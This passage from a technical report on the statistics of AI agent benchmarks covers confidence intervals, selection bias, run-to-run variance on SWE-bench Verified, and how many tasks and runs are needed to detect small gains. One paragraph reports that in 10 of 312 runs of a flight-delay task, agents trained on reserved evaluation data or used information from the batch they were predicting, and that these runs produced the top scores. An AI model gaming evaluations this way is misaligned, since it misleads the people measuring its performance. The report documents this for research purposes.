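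With so few groups, clustered standard errors become unreliable. Qiu tested a related method that repeatedly resamples whole projects from the results to see how much the score varies. With 40 issues from two projects, its 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time. With one project they never did, because differences between projects can't be measured from one project. Qiu corrects for this by estimating ρ from earlier systems' results on the same benchmark and widening the ordinary interval accordingly. The widened intervals contained the true score 94 or 95% of the time, and using three earlier systems worked nearly as well as using ten.

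Repeated attempts at one task are also a group, and it is easy to mistake them for independent attempts. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports an experiment with 36 coding tasks and 13 repeats. The original plan was based on the number of pairs of attempts, regardless of which task they belonged to. The design effect was between 2.4 and 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome. At the upper end, 13 repeats provided hardly more information than one. For one model, even a measured effect of 27.6 points was indistinguishable from chance.

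### Small benchmarks and the normal curve

The multipliers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies using it to approximate the distribution of an average when the number of tasks is large. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well this approximation works on small benchmarks. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, simulated 200 sets of test results for each, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions per set, and counted how often the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy. It did so 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

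The failure is most obvious when an agent fails or passes every task. If it fails all of 20 tasks, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, which implies certainty that the agent can never succeed. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead. It includes every true accuracy that is compatible with the observed score, given the chance variation that accuracy would produce. For 0 successes in 20, it runs from 0% to 16%. They also recommend Bayesian intervals, which start by assuming that all accuracies are equally likely and update that assumption with the results. Both kinds of interval contained the true accuracy at close to the stated rate, even with few questions.

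The Bayesian methods had an advantage in the main simulations because the true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that they assume. In simulations with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide, but their coverage was generally at least as good as the usual formula's. For grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups was reliable at every size tested. For paired comparisons on few questions, the Bayesian intervals again did better than the alternatives.

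The choice of interval matters little for detecting a one-point improvement. When the two simulated models were equally accurate, the normal and Bayesian paired intervals had very similar coverage, and the normal interval did worse only as the gap between the models grew. At 50 tasks, the smallest detectable gap is so much larger than one point that neither interval would make a one-point difference detectable. A correct interval is still useful because one that is too narrow would make the result look more certain than it is.

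### The best of twenty

The formula also assumes that the evaluator chose the two agents before looking at the scores, but developers often test many candidates and report the best.

Suppose a team tests 20 versions of an agent on 500 tasks, running each task once per version, and all 20 have the same success rate on every task. The highest score will still be on average about 1.9 standard errors above the true success rate, because that is how far the highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies above the mean. With σ² = 1/6, run-to-run noise alone gives a standard error of 1.8 points, so the top-scoring version appears on average 3.4 points better than it is. This bias grows slowly with the number of versions, from 1.2 standard errors for the best of 5 to 2.5 for the best of 100.

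Choosing the top scorer is still sensible, since it's more likely than the others to be the best, but its score tends to be too high. Running the winner again on the same 500 tasks gives a fair estimate of its success rate on those tasks. If the candidates are good at different things, though, the winner may also have won partly because these tasks happen to suit it, and only new tasks would reveal that.

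An evaluator can instead require stronger evidence from each comparison, most simply by dividing the 5% false-positive rate by the number of comparisons. For 20 comparisons, this raises *z*<sub>α/2</sub> from 1.96 to 3.02 and multiplies the number of tasks needed by 1.9. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tests 37 language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, uses a similar correction for all 666 pairs of models. With 100 observations, the correction raises the minimum detectable difference from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.28 with the correction would take about three times as many observations.

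### Gains that a weak test exaggerates

A test with low power misses most real improvements and overstates the ones it finds. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) brought this problem to the attention of language researchers. In its example, two models agree on 90% of a test's 500 items, and the new model is truly two points better. The test has a power of only about 25%. Because only an unusually large measured gap is significant, the significant results exaggerate the true gain by a factor of 1.9 on average, and a two-point improvement would be reported as almost four points. With 2,000 items, the power is nearly 80% and the exaggeration is only 10%.

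Card and colleagues then looked at existing benchmarks, mainly GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. For each test, they estimated the minimum detectable difference from the best model of May 2020 and compared it with the average gain in papers that claimed a new record.

| GLUE test | Items | Minimum detectable difference | Average claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
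| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 points | 0.63 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 points | 0.57 points |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 points | 1.31 points |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 points | 0.36 points |

On the three smallest tests, the typical claimed improvement was well below the smallest one the test could reliably detect. Most of the papers hadn't reported a significance test at all. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the claimed improvements came from comparisons with adequate power. These are estimates from a regression, but the same kind of calculation roughly matched the results on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test for which they had the models' answers. Nineteen of 143 submissions had improved enough on the practice data for the calculation to predict at least 80% power on the final test, and 14 of those 19 (74%) showed a significant gain there.

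Fewer than 2,000 items were enough to detect a one-point gain on SST-2 because the best models were right about 97% of the time and rarely disagreed. Agentic benchmarks usually have fewer tasks, and agents that solve half of them can disagree on far more of them. With 500 tasks, the 10% disagreement rate from Card and colleagues' example, and a true gain of one point, the test detects the gain about 11% of the time. A result is significant only when the measured gap is at least 2.8 points, so every significant estimate in the right direction is at least 2.8 times the true gain. About one significant result in thirty favours the weaker agent.

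## What repeated runs of the same agent show

Using Miller's formulas requires a value for σ², the average variance of a single attempt, which has to be estimated from repeated runs of real agents. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open-weight models repeatedly on SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is the same model after further training on coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from the French company Mistral. They ran each model in two scaffolds. They wrote the first, nano-agent, for their own experiments, so none of the models could have been trained on it. The second, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview's developers used it in training.

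The team also ran each model at two temperatures, zero and the one its developers recommend, which made twelve configurations. Each configuration ran ten times on all 500 tasks. The 60,000 attempts used 25.58 billion tokens and 1.88 million tool calls, or about 31 tool calls per attempt.

### Ten runs of each agent

The table gives the average score over ten runs, in percent, followed by the standard deviation of the ten scores.

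| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

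Depending on the configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym scored from 21.4% to 26.4% at its recommended temperature. A developer who got the lowest run before a change and the highest run after it would see a five-point improvement even if the change did nothing. Gaps of this size are ordinary, because with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the lowest and highest of ten runs typically differ by about 4.6 points.

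The twelve standard deviations range from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The agents could all share a true standard deviation of about 1.4 points, because a standard deviation calculated from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter of its value. Bartlett's test, which checks whether several groups have the same variance, gives a p-value of about 0.3, so there is little evidence that some agents are steadier than others.

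Most of the noise comes from a minority of the tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues report *pass@5*, the probability that at least one of five attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^5*, the probability that all five do. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, these were 76.2% and 49.1%. This means that in a typical set of five attempts, it solved about half the tasks every time, about a quarter never, and the remaining 27% only some of the time. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 37% of tasks only some of the time.

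### Where the figure of 36 runs comes from

Bjarnason and colleagues used their lowest, median and highest standard deviations to calculate how many runs of each agent an evaluator needs to detect a gain with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate.

| True gain | Standard deviation 0.7 | Standard deviation 1.5 | Standard deviation 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
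| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If each agent's score is the average of *r* runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 1.5 × √(2/*r*) points. The true gain must be 2.8 times this standard error, so for a one-point gain, *r* = 2 × (2.8 × 1.5 / 1)² = 35.3, which rounds up to 36 runs per agent. At 500 attempts per run, comparing the two agents takes 36,000 attempts, more than half the number used in the whole study.

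The number of runs needed depends on the square of the standard deviation, so a small error in the standard deviation changes it considerably. The figures of 8 and 51 runs are poor guides for planning because they come from the extremes of twelve imprecise estimates. The shared value of 1.4 points gives 30 runs. The single-run entries in the table apply only if the evaluator already knows the noise from earlier tests, because it can't be estimated from one run.

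Each agent is usually run only once. The standard error of the difference between two agents' scores is then 2.1 points, and a gap must exceed 4.2 points to be statistically significant. An agent that is truly one point better gets the lower score about 32% of the time with one run each, 21% with three runs each, and 7% with ten.

These results apply only to the fixed list of 500 tasks, because the spread of the ten scores reflects σ² and not task-sampling noise. If the two agents' success rates differed from task to task as much as in Miller's example (ω² = 1/9), 36 runs of each agent could detect a one-point lead on SWE-bench Verified, but the smallest lead they could detect on similar tasks in general would be 4.3 points.

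The figure of 36 runs also depends on the agents, which scored between 16% and 64% in this study. Scores vary less by chance when an agent solves nearly all the tasks. For an agent that solves 95% of them, σ² can't exceed 0.0475, so the standard deviation of a run is at most about 1.0 point, and 15 runs of each agent would be enough. More runs could be needed for agents whose scaffolds summarise or cut the context when it grows too long, as many commercial agents do. The study left these scaffolds out, and their effect on the noise is unknown.

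### How two attempts come apart

A language model chooses each token based on everything before it, so once two attempts differ by one token, the probabilities of all later tokens shift slightly. The difference may grow into a different tool call, which produces different output for the next step.

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of attempts at the same task in nano-agent and found that the first differing token came within the first 1% of the attempt. For DeepSWE-preview at its recommended temperature, the median position of that token was fifth after the shared instructions.

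One of their examples is a request to change Paginator, a part of the web framework Django that splits long lists into pages, so that a program can loop over the pages directly. Both of Qwen3-32B's attempts at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code".

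In the first attempt, the agent then guessed the file's path and searched only there. It had the right file but inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the syntax and made the attempt fail. In the second attempt, the agent searched the whole directory, studied the code's structure more carefully, and inserted the method in the right place.

The case shows how a small difference could decide the outcome, but it doesn't establish that this one did, because the first attempt had found the correct file and could still have put the method in the right place. To test the explanation, a researcher would have to restart the agent many times from each version of token 94 and compare the success rates.

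Early divergence also can't fully explain noisy scores, because nearly all attempts diverge early and most tasks still end the same way each time. Devstral-2's attempts diverged early, but all five attempts at a task gave the same result 73% of the time. An agent can take many routes to the same repair or the same failure. Early divergence matters when the agent can solve the task but some of its likely routes don't lead to a solution.

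### Why temperature zero does not remove the noise

At temperature zero, the model always takes the token with the highest score, so identical inputs should produce identical attempts. But the scores come from sums of many numbers, and a computer rounds as it adds, so the result depends slightly on the order of addition. In standard double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6.

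The order of addition can change with the hardware and with the *batch*, the group of requests that a server processes together, so other users' requests can affect the calculation. The effect is normally far too small to matter, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, it can change which one scores higher. An agent that writes thousands of tokens will encounter many such near-ties, and a different result in just one of them can change the rest of the run.

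In the experiments, temperature zero delayed the first difference between runs but did not prevent it. The median position of that difference moved from token 5 to token 56 for DeepSWE-preview and from token 9 to token 32 for Qwen3-32B. In all six combinations of model and scaffold, the standard deviation of the scores was at least as large at temperature zero as at the recommended temperature. The pooled standard deviations were 1.5 points at temperature zero and 1.2 points at the recommended temperature. These values are close enough for chance to explain the gap, so the experiments don't prove that temperature zero makes agents noisier, but they also show no large reduction in noise.

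When a lower temperature removes run-to-run noise, as in Miller's true-or-false example, it also adds task-sampling noise. With agents, it may add task-sampling noise without removing the run-to-run noise.

Changing the temperature also changes the agent under test. At temperature zero, DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points in nano-agent and 15 in R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2 hardly changed. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview leads Qwen3-32B by 10.5 points when both run at their recommended temperatures, but trails it by 3.1 points at zero. That reversal is more than four standard errors from zero, so noise doesn't explain it. An evaluator who chose temperature zero for precision would have picked the wrong model for anyone who uses the recommended settings.

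### Similar noise on other tasks

Smaller studies let us check whether the noise on SWE-bench Verified is typical. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark based on programmers' recent work. It has 16 scenarios, each with two simulated users, one relaxed and one mildly rude, making 32 test points. Across five runs, the mid-range model GLM-5.1 passed the automatic checks every time on 15 test points, sometimes on 16, and never on one.

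The benchmark's overall index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points on a 100-point scale, which Podivilov and colleagues take as a sign that such a small set is stable. But the index averages the pass rate with five scores from a language-model judge, which hides much of the noise in the pass rate. The mixed results imply that σ² is about 0.13. With 32 test points, the pass rate from a single run therefore has a standard error of about 6 points. Detecting a one-point difference in the pass rate would take about 630 runs of each agent.

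The same calculation works with the standard errors that Raoof and colleagues published for their three evaluation runs. The table shows the results for the best small model from their experiments with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes and failures. The last column gives the number of runs that a benchmark of 500 such tasks would need, calculated from each σ².

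| Source and tasks | Tasks | Runs | Success rate | σ² | Runs per agent to detect one point on 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues, software issues (median) | 500 | 10 | 16–64% | 0.11 | 36 |
| Podivilov and colleagues, programmers' work | 32 | 5 | 73% | 0.13 | 41 |
| Raoof and colleagues, software issues | 100 | 3 | 36% | 0.10 | 32 |
| Raoof and colleagues, terminal tasks | 89 | 3 | 13% | 0.06 | 19 |

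Three teams using different models and scaffolds found similar values, somewhat below the 0.17 in Miller's example. The only clearly lower value comes from the tasks that the agent nearly always fails. An evaluator without pilot data could reasonably start from a σ² of 0.1 for an agent that solves between a third and three quarters of its tasks.

Repeated evaluation of one model doesn't measure the noise from training, which also matters to developers. If a team trained the model again on the same data with different random choices, it would get a slightly different model with a different score. Let τ² be the variance in score between such models. With *n* tasks and *K* attempts at each, the variance of a training recipe's score on those tasks is τ² + σ²/(*nK*). More evaluation runs reduce only the second term, and the first falls only if the team trains more models.

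Raoof and colleagues trained eight models by reinforcement learning, each on tasks from a different source. Their evaluation runs imply a standard error of about 0.9 points for a model's average over three benchmarks, but they put the run-to-run reproducibility of these averages at 2.0 points. If the extra variation comes from training, more evaluation would not remove it. The best and worst sources were 7.6 points apart, so the choice of source clearly mattered. But six of the eight models scored within about two points of each other, so their order means little.

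### One task, 52 runs

A team that uses an agent for its own work may care about a single task. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied that situation in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, using a task in which the agent improves a program that predicts late flights. Each run is scored on a continuous scale, by the probability that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights that the agent never sees. They combined three agents (called scaffolds in this report) with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times.

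The averages of the six pairings differed by at most 0.0095, while the runs of a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107. So two runs of the same pairing usually differed by more than the averages of the best and worst pairings did. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two pairings on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker pairing scored higher in 28 to 44% of the possible draws.

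Because the task produces a program, the program can be rerun to help find where the variation in scores came from. Rerunning a finished program from scratch reproduced its score to within about 0.0002, and the choice of test flights accounted for a standard error of about 0.0005. Nearly all the remaining variation came from the agents acting differently from run to run, or from changes in the hosted models behind them.

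In 10 of the 312 runs, the agent broke the rules by training the program on data reserved for evaluation or using information from the batch of flights it was supposed to predict. These runs produced the seven highest scores. Excluding these 10 runs hardly changed the pairing averages, but someone who ran an agent many times and kept the highest score would probably have kept one obtained by breaking the rules.

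Switching to a larger model from the same family raised the score by 0.0091, a difference of seven standard errors, so the improvement was real. Yet the smaller model won 28% of the time when each model was run once. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that an evaluator would need 39 runs of each agent on the larger model, and 113 on the smaller, to detect the largest difference between agents on that model. The 39 is close to the 36 for SWE-bench Verified because both gaps equal about two thirds of a run-to-run standard deviation and both estimates use nearly the same formula, so it does not independently confirm the 36.

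Even 52 runs support only a narrow claim. On flights from the following year, the same programs kept a third of their improvement over the starting code, and the larger model's lead shrank from 0.87 to 0.44 standard deviations.

### Whether longer tasks are noisier

Bjarnason and colleagues argue that longer attempts should be noisier, because an early difference has more steps in which to grow. They didn't compare the noise on long and short tasks, so their experiments don't test this, and they leave longer tasks to future work. They also describe a study by Mustahsan and colleagues (2025) that measures an agent's consistency by the intraclass correlation, which here is the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between attempts at the same task. The study found that consistency varies with the model's ability and the task's complexity, which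 is not the same as its length.

The argument is plausible for the route an agent takes but incomplete for a pass-or-fail score, because the variance of an attempt's score depends on the probability of success. By the compounding formula, an agent that succeeds on 99% of its steps completes 90% of 10-step tasks, 50% of 69-step tasks and 5% of 300-step tasks. The variance of an attempt is 0.09, 0.25 and 0.05 respectively, so noise first rises with task length and then falls as failure becomes almost certain.

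Very long tasks can therefore produce scores that vary little between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 office tasks in business software, most of which take more than 100 steps. The best models completed 3.8% of them, or four tasks. At that success rate σ² can't exceed 0.037, a third of the median on software issues. The score is steady mainly because the agents almost always fail, so it is poorly suited to comparing them.

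The same benchmark also gives partial credit for intermediate results, and the agents' partial-credit scores were less consistent. Taking the best of three attempts at each task raised the average by about 8 points across four models. If scores on each task were roughly normally distributed, this gain would imply a typical standard deviation of about 9 points between attempts at the same task, and about 1 point for the average over 106 tasks. Shi and colleagues also found that agents pass fewer of the later checkpoints in a task than the early ones, but this lower success rate may or may not come with more noise.

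Even with the same time limit, results can vary much more between runs on some tasks than on others. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 twelve hours to improve the best published model on each of several scientific benchmarks, and ran it four times on six of them. The improvements ranged from 5.8 to 6.4% on a genomics benchmark, but were 64.4, 65.3, 32.5 and 29.4% on a benchmark about electricity flow in power grids, where the agent thought of a better training objective in two of the four runs. Four runs on six benchmarks with different metrics are limited evidence, but they suggest that results are noisier when they depend on whether the agent has one particular idea.

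So it remains a conjecture that each attempt becomes noisier as tasks get longer. Long tasks do make benchmark scores noisier, because benchmarks have fewer of them. With a σ² of 0.11, a single run has a standard error of 1.5 points on 500 tasks and 4.7 points on 50. To detect a one-point difference, an evaluator would need about 350 runs of each agent on the 50 tasks, compared with 36 on the 500.

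## What question-level records of many models show

Repeated runs of one agent give σ², but Miller's formula also includes ω², which measures how much one agent's lead over another varies from task to task. Estimating ω² requires results for both agents on every task. Wang collected millions of such results from public leaderboards and controlled experiments, mostly on short questions but also on SWE-bench Verified.

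### Comparing every pair

For each benchmark, Wang takes every pair of models and subtracts one model's result from the other's on each question. The variance of these differences gives the total noise in the comparison. When the models answered each question several times, Wang also splits this total into run-to-run noise and task-sampling noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, each model answered every problem about 1,000 times.

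In principle, every pair could have its own noise level. Two versions of one model might agree on nearly every question while two unrelated models with the same scores disagree on many, and then no single error bar would suit a whole leaderboard. Wang found few such surprises. With one answer per question, the standard error of a paired difference depends mainly on the number of questions *n* and the models' score *p*:

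SE ≈ √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

This is also the standard error of a single model's score. For two agents that each solve about half of 500 tasks, the standard error is 2.2 points. A gap must therefore exceed 4.4 points to be significant, and the minimum detectable difference is 6.3 points. Readers can apply this rule to published scores without question-level results.

Wang explains the rule with a U-shaped *beta distribution* of success rates, in which a model nearly always solves some questions, nearly always fails others, and has intermediate success rates on the rest. Half the variance of a single answer then comes from differences between questions and half from luck on each question. If two models have the same success rate on every question, pairing removes the half that comes from differences between questions, and the remaining halves, one from each model, add up to *p*(1 − *p*). For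 the twelve agent configurations in the previous section that Bjarnason and colleagues ran, the distribution also predicts a typical run-to-run standard deviation of 1.4 points, about the same as they measured.

The rule fails on multiple-choice tests when models score little better than guessing. Two SWE-bench Verified results from a system called SWE-Fixer also don't fit the rule. Wang attributes this to a deterministic filter that the system used instead of drawing a new answer.

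If the rule holds, a paired comparison needs about half as many questions as an unpaired one. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, checked this on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard of short questions. Pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15, close to Wang's value. The factor ranged from 1.33 to 5.39, so an evaluator comparing two particular models should measure the noise for that pair where possible.

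Kotawala also found that it is easy to apply the saving from pairing twice. Three of five standard formulas and calculators return the number of questions for one arm of an unpaired test. Multiplying that number by one minus the correlation between the models looks like the right adjustment for pairing, but it gives 515 questions in an example that needs 1,028. Even correct pairing on a large benchmark may not be enough to distinguish models with similar scores. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, four of the nine gaps between neighbours were too small to detect reliably with the test's 12,032 questions. Allowing for the grouping of questions by subject raised this to six.

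### What remains after pairing

Wang's other main finding is that, in paired comparisons, run-to-run noise is usually larger than task-sampling noise. On MATH500, the task-sampling error between different finished models is typically less than half the run-to-run error. Which source is larger depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise comes from task sampling at a temperature of 0.2 and from run-to-run variation at 0.8, while the total stays about the same.

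Averaging over repeated answers reduces only run-to-run noise, so it helps most after pairing has removed most of the task-sampling noise. Wang illustrates this with models that solve about half of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The last column below converts Wang's significance thresholds to 80% power.

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed for significance | Minimum detectable difference |
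|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 5.5 points | 11 points | 15 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 points | 8 points | 11 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points | 11 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points | 3–6 points |

Either method alone lowers the threshold from 11 points to 8, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. But even with unlimited answers, 164 problems are too few to support a general claim about a one-point difference.

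The SWE-bench Verified example is closer to what a developer does. Two variants of a coding agent, A and B, started from the same model but were trained differently. Developers usually plot the scores of successive *checkpoints*, the versions saved during training. B's curve lay above A's throughout. Such a plot doesn't show task-sampling noise, because every checkpoint is tested on the same 500 tasks. Wang therefore used the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws 500 tasks from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the gap between A and B each time.

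There was no significant difference between the two variants in an unpaired bootstrap. With pairing, B's lead was 1.7 standard errors, still below the usual threshold of 1.96. Wang then averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints, and the lead rose to 3.5 standard errors. Chance would produce a lead that large in fewer than one in a thousand comparisons.

Averaging worked so well because the task-sampling error in this comparison was only about one sixth of the run-to-run error. The developers' plot was a reasonable guide because the noise it left out was small. With 36 attempts per task, the two errors would be equal, and the smallest detectable difference between the agents would be about a quarter of what it is with single attempts.

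### More tasks or more runs

Combining Wang's ratio of one sixth with Bjarnason and colleagues' run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks makes it possible to calculate how many runs a general one-point claim would need.

With one run of each agent, the run-to-run standard error of the difference is 1.5 × √2, or 2.12 points, and the task-sampling error is a sixth of that, 0.354 points. To detect a one-point lead with 80% power, the total standard error can be at most 1/2.8, or 0.357 points. This limits the total variance to 0.1274, of which task sampling contributes 0.125. Repeated runs must therefore reduce the run-to-run variance from 4.5 to 0.0024, which takes about 1,870 runs of each agent.

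Doubling the number of tasks halves both variances. Task-sampling noise then takes up 0.0625 of the allowance. The run-to-run variance starts at 2.25 and has to fall only to 0.0649, which takes 35 runs.

| Tasks | Share of the allowance used by task-sampling noise | Runs per agent | Attempts per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 98% | 1,870 | 935,000 |
| 600 | 82% | 162 | 97,200 |
| 750 | 65% | 69 | 51,750 |
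| 1,000 | 49% | 35 | 35,000 |
| 2,000 | 25% | 12 | 24,000 |

The first hundred added tasks reduce the attempts needed per agent by nearly 840,000, while going from 1,000 tasks to 2,000 reduces them by only 11,000. For a claim about only the original 500 tasks, 36 runs of each agent are still enough.

The requirement of 1,870 runs is very sensitive to the ratio. Wang's website gives a task-sampling error of 0.22 points for training checkpoints on SWE-bench Verified, which would reduce the requirement to 57 runs. If the ratio were slightly above one sixth, such as 1 to 5.9, no number of runs would be enough. If it were one half, near the upper end of what Wang typically found between different models on MATH500, a general one-point claim would need at least 4,400 tasks, however often each agent tried them.

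A developer comparing two checkpoints may therefore be able to support a general claim of a one-point improvement with about as many tasks as SWE-bench Verified has, but comparing agents from different companies will probably take several times as many. Both comparisons could require even more tasks if the claim covers other software projects, because Wang did not correct for tasks that come from the same project.

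### Records of agentic tasks

The ratio of one sixth comes from closely related models, and most public records of other agents are unsuitable for measuring it. Stanford's AIMS lab publishes 67,000 results from 134 systems on SWE-bench Verified, but that is only one attempt per task by each system, which is too few to separate the two kinds of noise.

Some shorter agentic tasks have data from repeated attempts. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, gave two OpenAI models with web search 64 attempts at each question in GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use. For the older model, GPT-4o, differences between questions accounted for 56% of the variance on the easiest of three levels and 30% on the hardest, where only 6.6% of its attempts were correct. For GPT-5, the shares were 77% and 63%.

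These shares describe one agent's results, and they can be very different in a paired comparison. In Wang's SWE-bench Verified data, task-sampling noise accounts for about 67% of the variance of a single score but only about 1% of the variance of a paired difference, because hard tasks are hard for both models. A high share of task-sampling noise in one agent's results therefore doesn't mean repeated runs would be useless in a comparison.

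Mustahsan and colleagues also quantify the advantage of using more tasks before adding repeats. When variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, spreading 400 attempts over 100 tasks, with four attempts each, gives one agent's score a standard error 68% lower than making forty attempts at each of 10 tasks.

Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks, is a rare public benchmark with at least five attempts per task by each agent. An informal post on the forum LessWrong, *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, analyses 52,104 of these attempts by 26 agents. In 24 of the 25 pairs of adjacently ranked agents, the higher-ranked agent was not significantly better than the other. The post attributes this to the small number of tasks, because each agent was fairly consistent from one attempt to the next.

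That is probably only part of the explanation. Five attempts at each of 89 tasks is 445 attempts, fewer than in one run of SWE-bench Verified. If σ² is 0.1 for each agent, run-to-run noise alone would give the difference between two agents a standard error of about 2.1 points. The agents ranked fifth to thirteenth were within five points of each other, so adjacent agents were about 0.6 points apart on average. With five attempts per task, many of these neighbours would be indistinguishable even on the fixed list of 89 tasks.

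Five attempts per task are also too few to measure ω² well when it is small. Suppose two agents each have a σ² of 0.11. After five attempts each, luck alone gives the difference between their average results on a task a variance of 0.044. In the calculation with 500 tasks, ω² was only about 0.006, so an evaluator who treated all the variation in that difference as real would overestimate ω² about eightfold. On MATH500, Wang found that without a correction for this luck, estimates from five answers per question had a typical error of 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

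The correction subtracts the expected amount of luck, but the estimate of ω² remains imprecise when there are few tasks. With 50 tasks, it would have a chance error of roughly 0.01, larger than the 0.006 it is meant to measure. An evaluator with 50 long tasks and five attempts at each could not tell whether a general one-point claim would require 500 tasks or well over 1,000.

None of these records measures the balance between the two kinds of noise on tasks that take hours. The GAIA attempts lasted at most two minutes. On long, varied tasks, two agents might differ more from task to task because each has more chances to use its particular strengths, or they might differ less because both fail at the same obstacle. Finding out which would take many attempts by both agents at many long tasks.

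### Whether hard tasks can make up for small numbers

Many people who would never accept a benchmark of 100 multiple-choice questions accept small benchmarks for agents. Wang suggests that they do so because an agent can't succeed at a hard task by guessing. Solving even one important open problem in mathematics would be convincing evidence of a model's ability.

But the evaluator can't count on that success, because the model will almost certainly fail a problem that would be so impressive to solve, and another failure provides almost no information. Once agents solve a fair share of the tasks, the results vary by chance much as they do with guessing. Wang shows this with an imaginary agent that flips a coin on each task to decide whether to submit agent A's answer or agent B's. Its score varies because A and B succeed on different tasks, even if neither ever guesses. If that variation could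 easily produce the gap between A and B, the gap is weak evidence that one agent is better.

A job interviewer can learn a lot from a few hard problems by watching how the candidate solves them, but a benchmark usually records only pass or fail. Wang therefore concludes that smaller, harder benchmarks will probably need to get more information from each task.

### What an average can hide

Whether a real difference in average success rates matters depends partly on how people will use the model. In Wang's example, model A answers each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly 60% of the time, and model B does so 61% of the time.

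- With one answer per question, the difference has a standard error of 7 points, so the models are indistinguishable.
- Averaged over enough answers, B is certainly better by one point.
- If each model answers many times and submits its most common answer, both score 100%.

Training a model to give its most likely answer more consistently may therefore raise pass@1 without improving its accuracy with voting.

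Averaging can favour the wrong model. Suppose A solves every task 10% of the time, while B always solves half the tasks and never solves the others. B's average is 50% and A's is 10%. But if a reliable check can recognise a correct solution, as with formal mathematical proofs, A will solve every task given enough attempts, while B will still solve only half. Wang still recommends averaging for most controlled experiments, where the change being tested, such as a new model architecture, isn't aimed at the benchmark and isn't expected to greatly affect how varied the model's answers are.

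### Choosing benchmarks by signal and noise

Developers who test ideas on small models also need to know which benchmarks to trust. *Signal and Noise*, from the Allen Institute for AI, addresses this question with data on 465 models and 30 benchmarks. It defines *signal* as the largest difference between any two models' scores and *noise* as the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, both divided by the average score. This measure of noise includes variation from training but not from the sampling of tasks.

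The researchers used models trained on 25 different datasets. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that gave the better small model also gave the better billion-parameter model. This held more often on benchmarks with a higher ratio of signal to noise, with a correlation of 0.79. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted well how often it held.

They then tried three ways to improve the ratio:

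- **Dropping noisy subjects.** MMLU, a test of general knowledge, has 57 subjects. Keeping only the 16 with the best ratios raised the share of correct decisions by 2.6 points, and *Signal and Noise* reports a 32% reduction in error for MMLU. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of the questions had errors, half were also among the 20 with the worst ratios.
- **Averaging over checkpoints.** Decisions based on the average of all 30 benchmarks were right 71.3% of the time instead of 68.9%. The effect on most individual benchmarks was under a point, and on a few it was slightly negative.
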